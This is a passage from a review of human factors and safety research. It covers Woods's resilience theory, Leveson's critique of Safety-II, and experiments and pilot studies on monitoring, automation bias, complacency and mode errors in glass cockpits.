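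Woods set out a theory of graceful extensibility in 2018. It starts from two assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change continues, and derives ten general propositions about systems that have to adapt. The theory deals with units, which may be people, teams or whole organisations. The main argument runs as follows:

1. Each unit has finite resources, so it can handle only a limited range of demands.
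2. Because the world keeps changing, some events will fall outside that range.
3. A unit that has used up its ability to respond is saturated. To avoid sudden failure, it needs some way to extend its range as it approaches this point.
4. No unit can always do this alone, so it depends on neighbouring units that notice its difficulty and have capacity to lend.

Woods's usual example is a hospital emergency department after an accident with many casualties. The department copes with crises every day, but at some point it needs more staff, more space and quicker access to scans and tests from the rest of the hospital.

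A hypothetical example shows why the timing of a call for help matters. Suppose a hospital department can treat 12 seriously ill patients at once and already has nine. A coach crashes, and its injured passengers arrive one every ten minutes. The first three, at minutes 0, 10 and 20, fill the department. A team from another ward can open more places, but needs 35 minutes to get there. If the department calls the team only when a patient arrives and finds no place, at minute 30, help comes at minute 65, when four patients are waiting. If the department has the same beds and staff but calls when it first hears of the crash, ten minutes before the first patient arrives, help comes at minute 25 and nobody waits.

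The early call depends on what Woods calls anticipation. He described anaesthetists who picked up small signs that a busy period had become more likely and gathered resources before it began. People who wait for definite proof usually face a bigger problem by the time they act. The early call also depends on reciprocity, the willingness of neighbours to help even when doing so puts them at some disadvantage. If the hospital has cut every ward to the staff it needs on an average day, no ward has a team to send. Woods therefore argued that a constant search for efficiency can remove the capacity a system needs to handle surprises, often without anyone intending it.

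In a resilience guide from the International Risk Governance Center, Woods (2018) stressed that the ability to stretch has to exist before the event. Woods accepted that a team may keep to its plan, provided it can keep checking whether the plan still fits. He told Increment that NASA's Mission Control prepared in this way, with staff constantly rehearsing anomalies to practise working together on the unexpected rather than to memorise the response to one particular fault.

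For managers, this means supporting workers' adjustments as well as setting rules. Provan, Woods, Dekker and colleagues (2019) called this approach "guided adaptability". It moves some decisions closer to the people doing the work, while the organisation tries to understand how its systems usually succeed and sometimes fail.

The theory explains why a supervisor of automation who is near saturation needs early notice, time and someone to call, as well as an alarm and a stop button. Spare capacity costs money, and the theory does not specify how much is enough. Woods calls his propositions "proto-theorems" and has said they need further empirical testing.

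### Leveson's case for designing safety in

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, edited resilience engineering's founding book with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006. She later became one of the sharpest critics of the direction Hollnagel took. In 2014 he divided safety work into Safety-I, the effort to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong, and Safety-II, the effort to ensure that as many things as possible go right. According to Hollnagel, practitioners of Safety-I react to accidents and see people mainly as a hazard, whereas practitioners of Safety-II see people as a resource that makes a system flexible.

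Leveson (2020) replied in *Safety III* that Safety-I was a straw man. In 40 years of safety engineering she had never encountered it, except perhaps in a few very unsophisticated organisations. Hollnagel had said engineers believe that designers can foresee everything that can go wrong, but Leveson had never met an engineer who believed this, and engineers commonly call what they miss "unknown unknowns". Hollnagel also claimed that designers want users to respond like automata, which he and Dekker repeated in 2024. Leveson answered that designers who wanted this would replace the users with computers. In her experience, engineers expect people not to behave like machines, and many designs rely on operators to detect and correct faults.

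In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) starts her positive case by defining safety differently, as freedom from losses that the people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to such a loss. Engineers identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, and build in controls for the rest. For example, if a hospital sometimes gives patients the wrong medicine, many of them will come to no harm, but studying those cases will not solve the problem. The hospital has to find out how the wrong medicine reaches a patient and change the process to prevent it.

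These controls include management, regulation, training, incentives and the flow of information as well as technology, and Leveson attributes much of aviation's improvement to changes in organisations as well as aircraft. After an accident, investigators should ask why the whole structure of controls failed to prevent the loss, rather than look for a single root cause. She accepts that people vary their performance, usually for good reasons. The designer's job is to make sure that this variation is not dangerous and that the system stays safe even if someone goes beyond the expected limits.

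Leveson therefore called Safety-II "a giant step backward". She argued that it relies almost entirely on the behaviour of operators, and that industries that relied on operators in this way in the past had many accidents and blamed the operators for them. She considered flexibility and resilience worthwhile goals, but argued that engineers have to build them into the whole system.

She also objected to learning from what goes right. A chemical plant can meet its daily production quota and pollute its surroundings on the same day, so more success of one kind does not mean fewer accidents. Success can even increase the danger, because people who have had no accidents become overconfident and change their behaviour. Reliability does not guarantee safety either. A gun that always fires is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping centre, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

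In *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, the Danish Society for Patient Safety described Leveson's 2020 paper as thorough and noted that it draws on safety models from the Second World War. Leveson says that aerospace and defence engineers have used her approach since the 1950s. One objection to the approach is that no set of controls can cover hazards that nobody has identified, so people have to deal with them.

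Leveson's criticism is most convincing against Hollnagel's account of engineering practice, for which she found few examples and almost no citations. But her 2020 critique covers only two of his books, and much of it does not apply to Woods's theory. Woods does not measure safety by counting successes, and he shares her distrust of a good record. She also agrees that a system should let people be flexible and handle unexpected events.

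Leveson and Woods differ mainly over how far designers can predict the behaviour of a whole system. Leveson thinks engineers usually can, because they know the design. Woods thinks that hidden connections and constant change will keep producing surprises, and in the slides *Resilience is a Verb* he wrote that systems succeed "despite their design" because some people supply what is missing. The two positions suit different hazards. Nobody should rely on an operator's ingenuity to control a known hazard if a simple automatic device would do it better. An emergency department cannot list every disaster it will face, so it needs staff who can improvise.

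### Measuring resilience

The vocabulary of resilience engineering has made it difficult to assess. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, a critique of Safety-II, noted that much the same ideas are also called Human and Organizational Performance and Safety Differently. Even a sympathetic introduction, *Safety-II and Resilience Engineering in a Nutshell* (Ham, 2020), acknowledged that safety professionals still seemed to struggle with the basic concept. Woods, in his slides, separates four meanings of "resilience": recovering from a shock, withstanding known disturbances, stretching at the limits, and remaining able to adapt over many cycles of change. A company could do well on one and badly on another.

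A deeper problem is that resilience is a potential to respond to surprises that have not happened yet, which a company cannot count as it counts accidents. If researchers call a hospital resilient because it survived a disaster, they cannot then use its resilience to explain why it survived, so they need a measure they can take beforehand.

Hollnagel's answer was the Resilience Assessment Grid, a set of questions about how well an organisation responds to events, monitors its situation, learns and anticipates. Staff rate each ability, and the organisation repeats the exercise to look for changes. The ratings can reveal a weakness, such as a ward with no agreed way of calling for help. But they are largely staff opinions of their own workplace. A high score is useful evidence of resilience only if organisations with high scores later cope better.

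Woods and John Wreathall borrowed a graph from materials testing, in which an engineer pulls on a metal bar and records how far it stretches. Their version replaces the pull with demand on an organisation. At first the organisation stretches smoothly, using its normal plans and staff. Beyond a certain point it can continue only if people find extra capacity, and eventually it fails. The graph draws attention to how people behave near the limit, where accident counts provide little information. It is harder to draw for a hospital than for a metal bar, because a hospital's demand and stretch have no standard units.

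Woods also rejects three reasons organisations give for not investing in this capacity: that serious surprises are rare, that their record is improving, and that people respond badly only when they break the rules. Observers can test at least the first claim by recording how often people at work have to deal with something the plan did not cover.

Leveson's approach has an advantage here, because an inspector can check whether a hazard has a control and whether the control works. This doesn't measure safety completely either, since the inspector cannot check for hazards missing from the list. Drills can test part of what resilience engineers care about. For example, a hospital can stage an unannounced rush of patients and time how long staff take to ask for help and how long the help takes to arrive.

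## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and taking over

In a laboratory, psychologists can make a machine fail at a chosen moment for dozens of people in turn and record who notices. They can also compare these people with others who do the same task without the machine, which accident reports don't allow. Such experiments can test Bainbridge's claims about attention and takeover. Research on attention began well before anyone worried about cockpit computers.

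### Watching for rare signals

In the Second World War, radar operators on British patrol aircraft searched their screens for hours for the faint echo of a submarine, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a watch should last. Norman Mackworth, whose vigilance experiments Bainbridge later cited, built a test to find out and reported it in 1948. Participants sat alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face while a pointer moved around it in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and participants had to press a key when they saw this.

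Participants missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter in each later half-hour. Because they still caught nearly three-quarters in the second hour, the results support Strauch, who claims that monitoring declines, more than Bainbridge, who claims that it becomes impossible. Mackworth found that he could prevent most of the decline by telling participants each time whether they had caught or missed a jump. Supervisors of automation seldom get such feedback, because a failure that everyone overlooks may leave no trace until it causes damage.

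Mackworth's participants had one simple task and did it without a machine's help, whereas most supervisors of automated systems have other work to do and watch a machine that is usually right.

### Steady equipment and divided attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) added both of these features. Its two experiments had 40 participants, who used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

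After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than participants with the variable one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. So the failures were easy enough to see, but participants missed them when they had to divide their attention. Parasuraman and colleagues called these results the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance.

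The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose automated routine was consistently poor. The result is therefore narrower than the common summary that people stop watching reliable machines. One interpretation is that people form an opinion of a machine early and allocate their attention accordingly, but cannot settle on an opinion when its reliability keeps changing.

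Driving experiments also suggest that competing tasks matter. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and with highly automated driving, in which the car also steers. With either kind of automation, drivers who turned to other tasks had poorer situation awareness than drivers in manual control. Highly automated driving gives more opportunity to look away, because drivers using cruise control still have to attend to the road.

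### Taking over after watching

After people notice that an automated system has failed, they still have to take over its work. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this step using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, helped people make decisions. They varied how much control participants kept. When the expert system failed, participants had to decide without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept more control lost less awareness.

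Endsley and Kiris considered whether people had stopped paying attention, received different feedback from the automated task, or processed the information passively because they did not have to act on it. They concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. A passenger who watches the road for an hour may likewise be unable to find the way back, because only the driver had to choose each turn. If this explanation is right, keeping supervisors awake and looking at the screen will not fully prepare them to take over. A supervisor of the chemical reactor discussed earlier may notice a fault promptly but still need more of the time budget to understand it.

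The finding suggested a compromise in which the machine does part of the work and the person stays involved in decisions. Endsley and David Kaber tested a range of such arrangements in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using a control task in which conditions kept changing. Results in this line of research have varied between experiments, and no single level of automation has proved best for every purpose.

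### Following wrong prompts and missing silent ones

Automation can also mislead people who have better evidence in front of them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. These tasks produced 100 events that needed a response.

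Half the students also had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the instruments were always right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) summed up the warning as "Don't trust it completely." Participants could therefore catch all of the aid's errors by checking the instruments.

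| Average result per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka called missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error. Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events on which it was silent, compared with 3% for people without it, and they followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six. Participants with the aid still did better overall, because it helped with the ordinary events, which were much more numerous.

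Skitka counted any response to a silent event, even the wrong button, as a sign that the participant had noticed it, but she counted only correct responses to the ordinary events. The 3% figure therefore understates how often unaided people made errors. They failed to give the right response to about 18% of the ordinary events.

The aid announced 94% of events, but participants estimated on average that it announced only 81%. They depended on it even though they underestimated its reliability, so excessive confidence does not fully explain their dependence. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and notes that the two are often only weakly correlated. A busy person, for example, may depend on a machine without trusting it much.

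Participants who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer omission and commission errors. (Skitka's text states the opposite, but the correlations in her table support this reading.) Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Participants gave these opinions in a questionnaire after the flights, so their answers may partly reflect how they explained their own behaviour. People who had the aid found the work just as difficult as those without it and were no better at tracking the target.

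A participant who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first weak automation bias and the second strong. They regard the weak form as close to complacency and the strong form as deference to the machine. Making the gauges easier to see would help only with the weak form. The button presses Skitka recorded cannot distinguish the two, and she ran later studies that showed participants both the gauge readings and the computer's instructions plainly, to find out whether they discounted the gauges.

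Pilots have made the same kind of error. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator experiment in which Mosier and others presented pilots with a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that contained an incorrect instruction to shut down the other engine. Three-quarters of the pilots followed it, despite contrary indications in the cockpit. Of the pilots using a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

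Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace. This seems to conflict with Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that people monitored a single task efficiently, but the tasks were different. A malfunction on a simple display is obvious to anyone who looks, whereas a heart trace needs interpretation, and a person who is unsure has more reason to defer to the computer.

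### Why a supervisor is not an independent barrier

Safety engineers often protect against a hazard with two barriers, so that harm occurs only if both fail. When a person supervises a machine, the rate of failures that get past both is:

**residual failure rate = machine's failure rate × share of those failures that the person misses**

The calculation is simple if the second number is the same for every machine the person supervises, but the experiments give reasons to doubt that it is. The following numbers are invented.

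| | Machine fails | Person misses | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 10 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Somewhat better machine | 5 in 1,000 | 50% | 2.5 in 1,000 |
| Much better machine | 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 0.7 in 1,000 |

The much better machine fails a tenth as often as the original, but the number of failures that get through falls by only 30%. An engineer who assumed that the supervisor would still miss 10% would expect 0.1 in 1,000 to get through, when the true figure is 0.7. The somewhat better machine makes the whole system less safe, because it fails half as often but the supervisor misses five times as large a share of the failures. More generally, improving the machine makes the system less safe if the share of failures missed rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Even if the supervisor missed every failure of the much better machine,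 only 1 in 1,000 would get through.

Skitka's results allow the same calculation with measured numbers. The aid failed to flag 6 of every 100 events. People without an aid missed 3% of those 6, so an engineer who treated the person as an independent barrier would expect 0.18 misses per 100 events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 per 100, more than 13 times as many. They still caught more than half of the events the aid failed to flag, so the human check had some value.

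The formula leaves out the harm a supervisor can do when the machine is right. In Skitka's experiment, someone who always obeyed the aid without looking at the instruments would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. Participants with the aid averaged 88.67. They responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but made errors on about five of the 88 on which it was correct. They did better than participants without an aid, but scarcely better than the aid would have done alone.

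Adding another person may not help either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, and found them equally likely to miss events that the aid failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Skitka's NASA report describes 48 crews and 48 individuals, all students. Overall, they missed an average of 1.85 of six unreported events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Both crew members were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A second person with nothing else to do might have been more useful. Even so, two people who rely on the same aid can easily overlook the same failure, so multiplying their separate error rates would underestimate the risk that both miss it.

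The evidence that people miss a larger share of failures as machines improve is less direct than the evidence that the two barriers depend on each other. Skitka did not vary the reliability of her aid, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that consistency mattered. But vigilance researchers have often found that people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer. Wickens makes a related argument about what he calls black swans. If an automatic system fails in 0.1% of cases, a typical user may never experience a failure and will not expect one. The first failure is then the hardest to handle, and with a very reliable machine it may be the only one the user ever experiences.

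### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more within one stage of the work or extended to a later stage, for example by choosing an action as well as analysing information. They ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated and used a statistic called Kendall's tau to measure how closely each outcome followed the ranking. A tau of 1 means that the outcome rose consistently with automation, –1 that it fell consistently, and 0 that there was no overall trend.

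Performance in routine operation improved with more automation (average tau 0.51). When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, they performed worse if they had had more automation (–0.34). Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack analogy, because a taller tree falls harder. Situation awareness also declined with more automation (–0.29). These declines seemed most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Workload fell somewhat, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

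Tau measures the order of results but not their size. An average of –0.34 means that takeovers tended to get worse with more automation, but they could have been slower by a second or by a minute. The pattern also doesn't show that designers should use less automation. Systems spend nearly all their time in routine operation, so the right choice depends on how often failures occur and how much harm they do. A designer might accept a slow takeover in a warehouse but not in an aircraft.

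Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, questioned whether the pattern applies to professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. They compared these four with their own nuclear-simulator experiment, mentioned earlier, which tested four levels of procedure automation.

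The five experiments show no consistent pattern. In routine operation, more automation went with better performance among airline pilots and worse performance among military personnel working outside their expertise. It made no difference to performance in the other three experiments. Among the nuclear operators, workload did not change either, but situation awareness rose with automation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack analogy predicts, and the effect was large by the usual standards. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that the model may work for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that complex plants behave in a fundamentally different way.

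Their evidence is weaker on takeovers. Their table has no figure for how well the nuclear operators performed when they had to resume the work by hand, which is what matters most for oversight. This is consistent with the objection by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues that the experiment was not a proper test. One of the other four studies, with air traffic controllers, measured takeovers and found no effect. But the method ranks outcomes by whether they differ significantly, so an experiment too small to detect a difference scores zero, the same as if no difference existed. Experiments with professionals are often small because licensed operators are scarce and their time is expensive.

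Jamieson and Skraaning also reported that practitioners had found levels of automation unhelpful. Several airlines had written policies around fixed levels and then dropped them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. These reports are evidence against using the scale as a design tool, but they do not show whether a drilling crew would cope well if its automation failed.

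Kaber, who had run several of the experiments, also worried that their results were inconsistent, but he wanted a more detailed model, whereas Jamieson and Skraaning were willing to consider abandoning the approach. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's concerns. The claim that automation makes people perform worse when they have to take over has reasonable support in simple laboratory tasks, but so far it has had very little testing among experts in realistic ones.

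### What students in short sessions can show

Using students instead of professionals could bias the results in either direction. Students do not know the process well, and nothing serious happens if they fail, so an experiment may overstate how badly a trained crew would do. But in 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency and automation bias both occur in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure complacency. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 study by Mosier and others in which more experienced pilots, who have seen the equipment work many more times, were more likely to make omission errors.

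A more serious difference is that faults occur more often in experiments than in real operations. Skitka's participants had been warned that the aid was imperfect, and it made 12 errors in about 67 minutes. Experimenters need many failures to collect enough data in a short session. A supervisor of real equipment may wait years for a failure, so the laboratory results probably understate how often such a person would miss one.

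Short sessions also limit what an experiment can measure. Parasuraman and colleagues observed each participant for two hours, long enough for complacency to appear but not for a skill to fade. Experiments this short cannot show whether, over months, an operator would learn which faults tend to occur and watch for those, or stop looking altogether.

Laboratory failures are also unusually clear, because the experimenter knows exactly when the aid misses an event or the expert system stops. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses a proposal by Skraaning and Jamieson to broaden the idea of automation failure to cover cases in which each component works but the combination does not. In a hospital, for instance, several monitoring devices can each work correctly but together produce so many alarms that staff tire of responding. Chiou accepts that such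 failures matter but doubts that anyone can assign them neatly to the automation, the operator or the organisation. We can learn little about them from experiments with a single faulty aid, because they have no single moment at which a supervisor should have noticed that the machine had failed.

### Are complacency and situation awareness explanations?

In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel argued that complacency and situation awareness, concepts that many of these experiments use, are folk models, meaning familiar labels that people mistake for explanations. If an investigator concludes that a crew was complacent only because they missed a failure, the conclusion restates the miss without explaining it. Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that such claims are almost impossible to disprove, since any missed signal can count as a loss of awareness, and that researchers apply the labels far beyond the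 settings in which they first used them.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concepts and that researchers can measure them separately from the outcome. In a common method for measuring situation awareness, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks participants what is happening and what will happen next. Their answers may not match their performance. A pilot can understand the situation well and still fly badly, or understand little and have a smooth flight because the autopilot is working. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that the concepts help designers, because someone who lacks awareness needs a different remedy from someone who has too much to do.

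The reply works well for situation awareness if researchers measure it before the failure, because they can then use it to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Endsley and Kiris measured awareness and decision time separately, so the link they found between the two was not true by definition.

The term "complacency" is harder to defend. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh inferred complacency from poor detection, and they seem to acknowledge the problem by putting the word in quotation marks in their title. Because they controlled the machine's reliability themselves, they could show that steady reliability caused people to miss more failures, but that result doesn't depend on calling the behavior complacency. The psychologist Neville Moray proposed a stricter test, in which a researcher must show that operators checked the machine less often than they should have, given how often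 it fails and what else they had to do. Even operators who divide their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures, because they cannot look everywhere at once.

Newer concepts can have the same weakness. Jamieson and Skraaning, who sympathise with the critics, warned against "nuevo-folk models" that explain everything by a single idea such as trust or teamwork. A researcher who blames an accident on poor teamwork between pilot and autopilot also needs evidence of the poor teamwork other than the accident itself. In a laboratory, eye-tracking or a record of which displays people opened can provide that evidence. After a real accident, investigators often know only what the crew did and what the instruments showed, and can seldom establish what anyone was paying attention to.

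## Studies of pilots, clinicians and software engineers at work

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students who used the equipment for an hour or two, whereas professionals use theirs for years. To learn how automation affects professionals, researchers have sent them questionnaires, collected their incident reports, watched them at work and tested them in realistic simulators. The researchers usually had less control than in the laboratory, because they could not make real equipment fail for dozens of crews, but they found problems that an experimenter might not have thought to include.

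### What surprised airline pilots

In the 1980s airlines began to fly aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replaced many of the dials. The most important new device was the flight management system, which can fly a route after pilots type it in with the altitudes and speeds they want. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years of work with crews at two US airlines who flew one of these aircraft, the Boeing 757. The pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about the effects on workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. In a later set of slides, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener explained that the new cockpits required less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives.

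Wiener also asked the pilots whether they agreed with a series of statements. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then both at Ohio State University, report these figures in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a NASA report that reprints several of their studies. They wanted to find out what surprised the pilots.

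For a study first published in 1992, 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline received a questionnaire asking them to describe actual incidents, and 135 replied. The largest group of problems concerned automatic climbs and descents, which many pilots could not picture in advance. Another 54 reports described the computer rejecting what pilots typed, often because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software and each required the data in its own format.

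One pilot described a descent that did not start automatically. Air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have begun to descend, and its speed dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The dive triggered an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

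Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with an unusual experience to report had more reason to do so. The counts show how many pilots reported a problem, not how often it happened per flight. Sarter therefore sat in on 15 simulator sessions with ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews mastered routine operations within the first few sessions. In the last sessions, their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together. They had much the same difficulties as the experienced pilots in the survey, which makes it less likely that the survey merely collected unusual stories.

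### Mode error and automation surprise

Many of these problems involved modes. A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with an input. When caps lock is on, for example, a letter key types a capital instead of a small letter. A person makes a mode error by doing what would be right in one mode when the machine is in another. This requires both a machine in which one action has several meanings and a person who has lost track of which meaning applies.

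Sarter and Woods gave the example of an airliner mode called "open descent". In this mode the engines go to idle, the aircraft keeps up its speed by pitching down, and the automation ignores any altitude limits the pilots have programmed. Pilots can select the mode deliberately, but dialling in a lower altitude also activates it, though only while the aircraft is levelling off within 200 feet of its previous target. A pilot who does not realise how close the aircraft is to that target may therefore start a descent without knowing it. Sarter and Woods believed this had happened before a crash at Bangalore, India, in 1990.

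Early research on mode errors dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user gives a command. Flight automation can also change mode because the aircraft has reached a target, or to protect it from flying too fast or too slowly. In the 1992 survey, 28 reports concerned changes of this kind. The most common one works as follows:

1. The pilot selects the vertical speed mode and asks for a steep climb, and the automation holds that rate of climb.
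2. The climb is too steep for the available power, so the aircraft slows down.
3. When the speed leaves its target range, the automation switches to another mode, called level change, to restore a safe speed. The pilot has not touched anything.
4. A short label changes on one of the displays. A busy pilot who has no reason to expect a change may not look at it.
5. The rate of climb changes sharply, and the pilot, who still thinks the vertical speed mode is in control, cannot explain why.

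An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its supervisors did not expect and cannot explain. Wiener wrote that the three most common questions in glass cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

Pilots of automated aircraft can make a mode error by doing nothing, because they do not know that they need to intervene, whereas users of a word processor have to press a key to make one. Pilots may also discover a wrong setting long after they made it, since the flight management system can follow a program from takeoff to landing. Either pilot can change a setting without the other's agreement, so each has to keep track of the other as well as the machine.

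Displays can make it harder to tell which mode the automation is in. In one glass cockpit, pilots used the same window to enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent. A rate of 2,500 feet a minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost identical, and only the mode label distinguished them.

### What pilots failed to predict

Pilots in a survey can describe only the surprises they noticed. In a study published in 1994, Sarter and Woods therefore tested 20 airline pilots for gaps in knowledge that the pilots might not know they had. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers designed the trip around the problems from the earlier studies and asked questions during its quieter parts.

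Most pilots handled the routine tasks without difficulty. They did much worse on unusual events that demanded a quick response:

- **Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots.** At this speed an automatic throttle is still pushing the levers towards takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection when they described what they would do. Three of these remembered it when the researchers asked about it directly. Of the four who included it, one knew only that it was the standard procedure.
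- **Predicting the mode labels during takeoff.** Five pilots named both of the main labels they should see, 12 named one of them, and three named neither.
- **Leaving the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic.** Three pilots knew all three ways of doing this. Fourteen suggested at least one that would not have worked.
- **Noticing a lost guidance signal during the final descent.** Some pilots took several minutes, although they were looking at the display from which the indicators had disappeared.

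Some pilots could recite how the automatic throttle behaved but did not apply that knowledge when they had to abandon the takeoff. Sarter and Woods called this inert knowledge. Others were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The pilots had more trouble than the earlier surveys suggested, so self-reports may underestimate gaps in understanding. The same researchers had seen similar overconfidence among doctors using automated devices in operating rooms.

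The experiment was small, and some of its questions tested what pilots said rather than what they did. Two participants thought they could hold the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would react in time, but did not test this. They also included several events in one hour that a pilot may seldom meet in years of flying, so the failure rates indicate how well prepared the pilots were, not how often such problems arise on ordinary flights.

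Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots at least once entered a new target but forgot to activate the mode that would use it. Experienced pilots also chose more sensibly among the modes. At low altitude, 93% of them used a simple control panel to join a new course, which let them keep looking up, while 83% of the trainees programmed the flight computer. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, when there was more time, most of the experienced pilots used the computer.

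Experienced pilots coped with complicated equipment partly by sticking to the few methods they knew well. The 737-300 offered at least five ways to change altitude, and a pilot could fly for years without using them all. This is practical, but it means that pilots rarely discover what they have misunderstood about the other methods until an unusual event forces them to use one.

### Reports from later decades

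Airlines and manufacturers have had more than thirty years to act on these findings. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, a 1996 review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still concluded that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what automation could do and how it behaved. AeroSafety World (2008) quoted a government and industry working group as saying that design and training had improved greatly over the previous decade, but that incident reports suggested crews were still having trouble with the automation.

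In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, a dissertation at the Vienna University of Technology, Hörhager (2025) analysed 496 more recent reports that pilots sent between 2017 and 2024 to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database where crews and others describe incidents in their own words. Hörhager picked out reports that involved automation, sorted them by type of problem, and checked how far different people agreed on the sorting. The problems included programming errors in the flight management system, breaches of altitude limits, unstable approaches to landing and alerts about nearby terrain. Some reports also described distraction, dependence on the automation and loss of skill.

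These reports show that pilots of current aircraft still run into the kinds of trouble that Sarter and Woods described, but they cannot show whether such trouble has become more or less common. Calculating a rate would require a figure such as the number of flights on which crews used the same equipment, which a reporting system does not supply. Pilots also choose what to report, and some will not have noticed that anything went wrong. Researchers can at least ask pilots for missing details. Orlady (1991) reports in *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* that NASA staff telephoned pilots of automated aircraft who had filed reports and asked them a prepared list of questions.

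Researchers disagree about what causes the surprises. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasted two explanations. In one, a pilot falls short of a correct standard of monitoring and understanding, which suggests correcting the pilot. In the other, which Dekker calls sensemaking, the crew and their instruments together build an account of what is happening, and the surprise comes when new evidence no longer fits it. This explanation suggests looking at what the training, manuals and displays had led the crew to expect.

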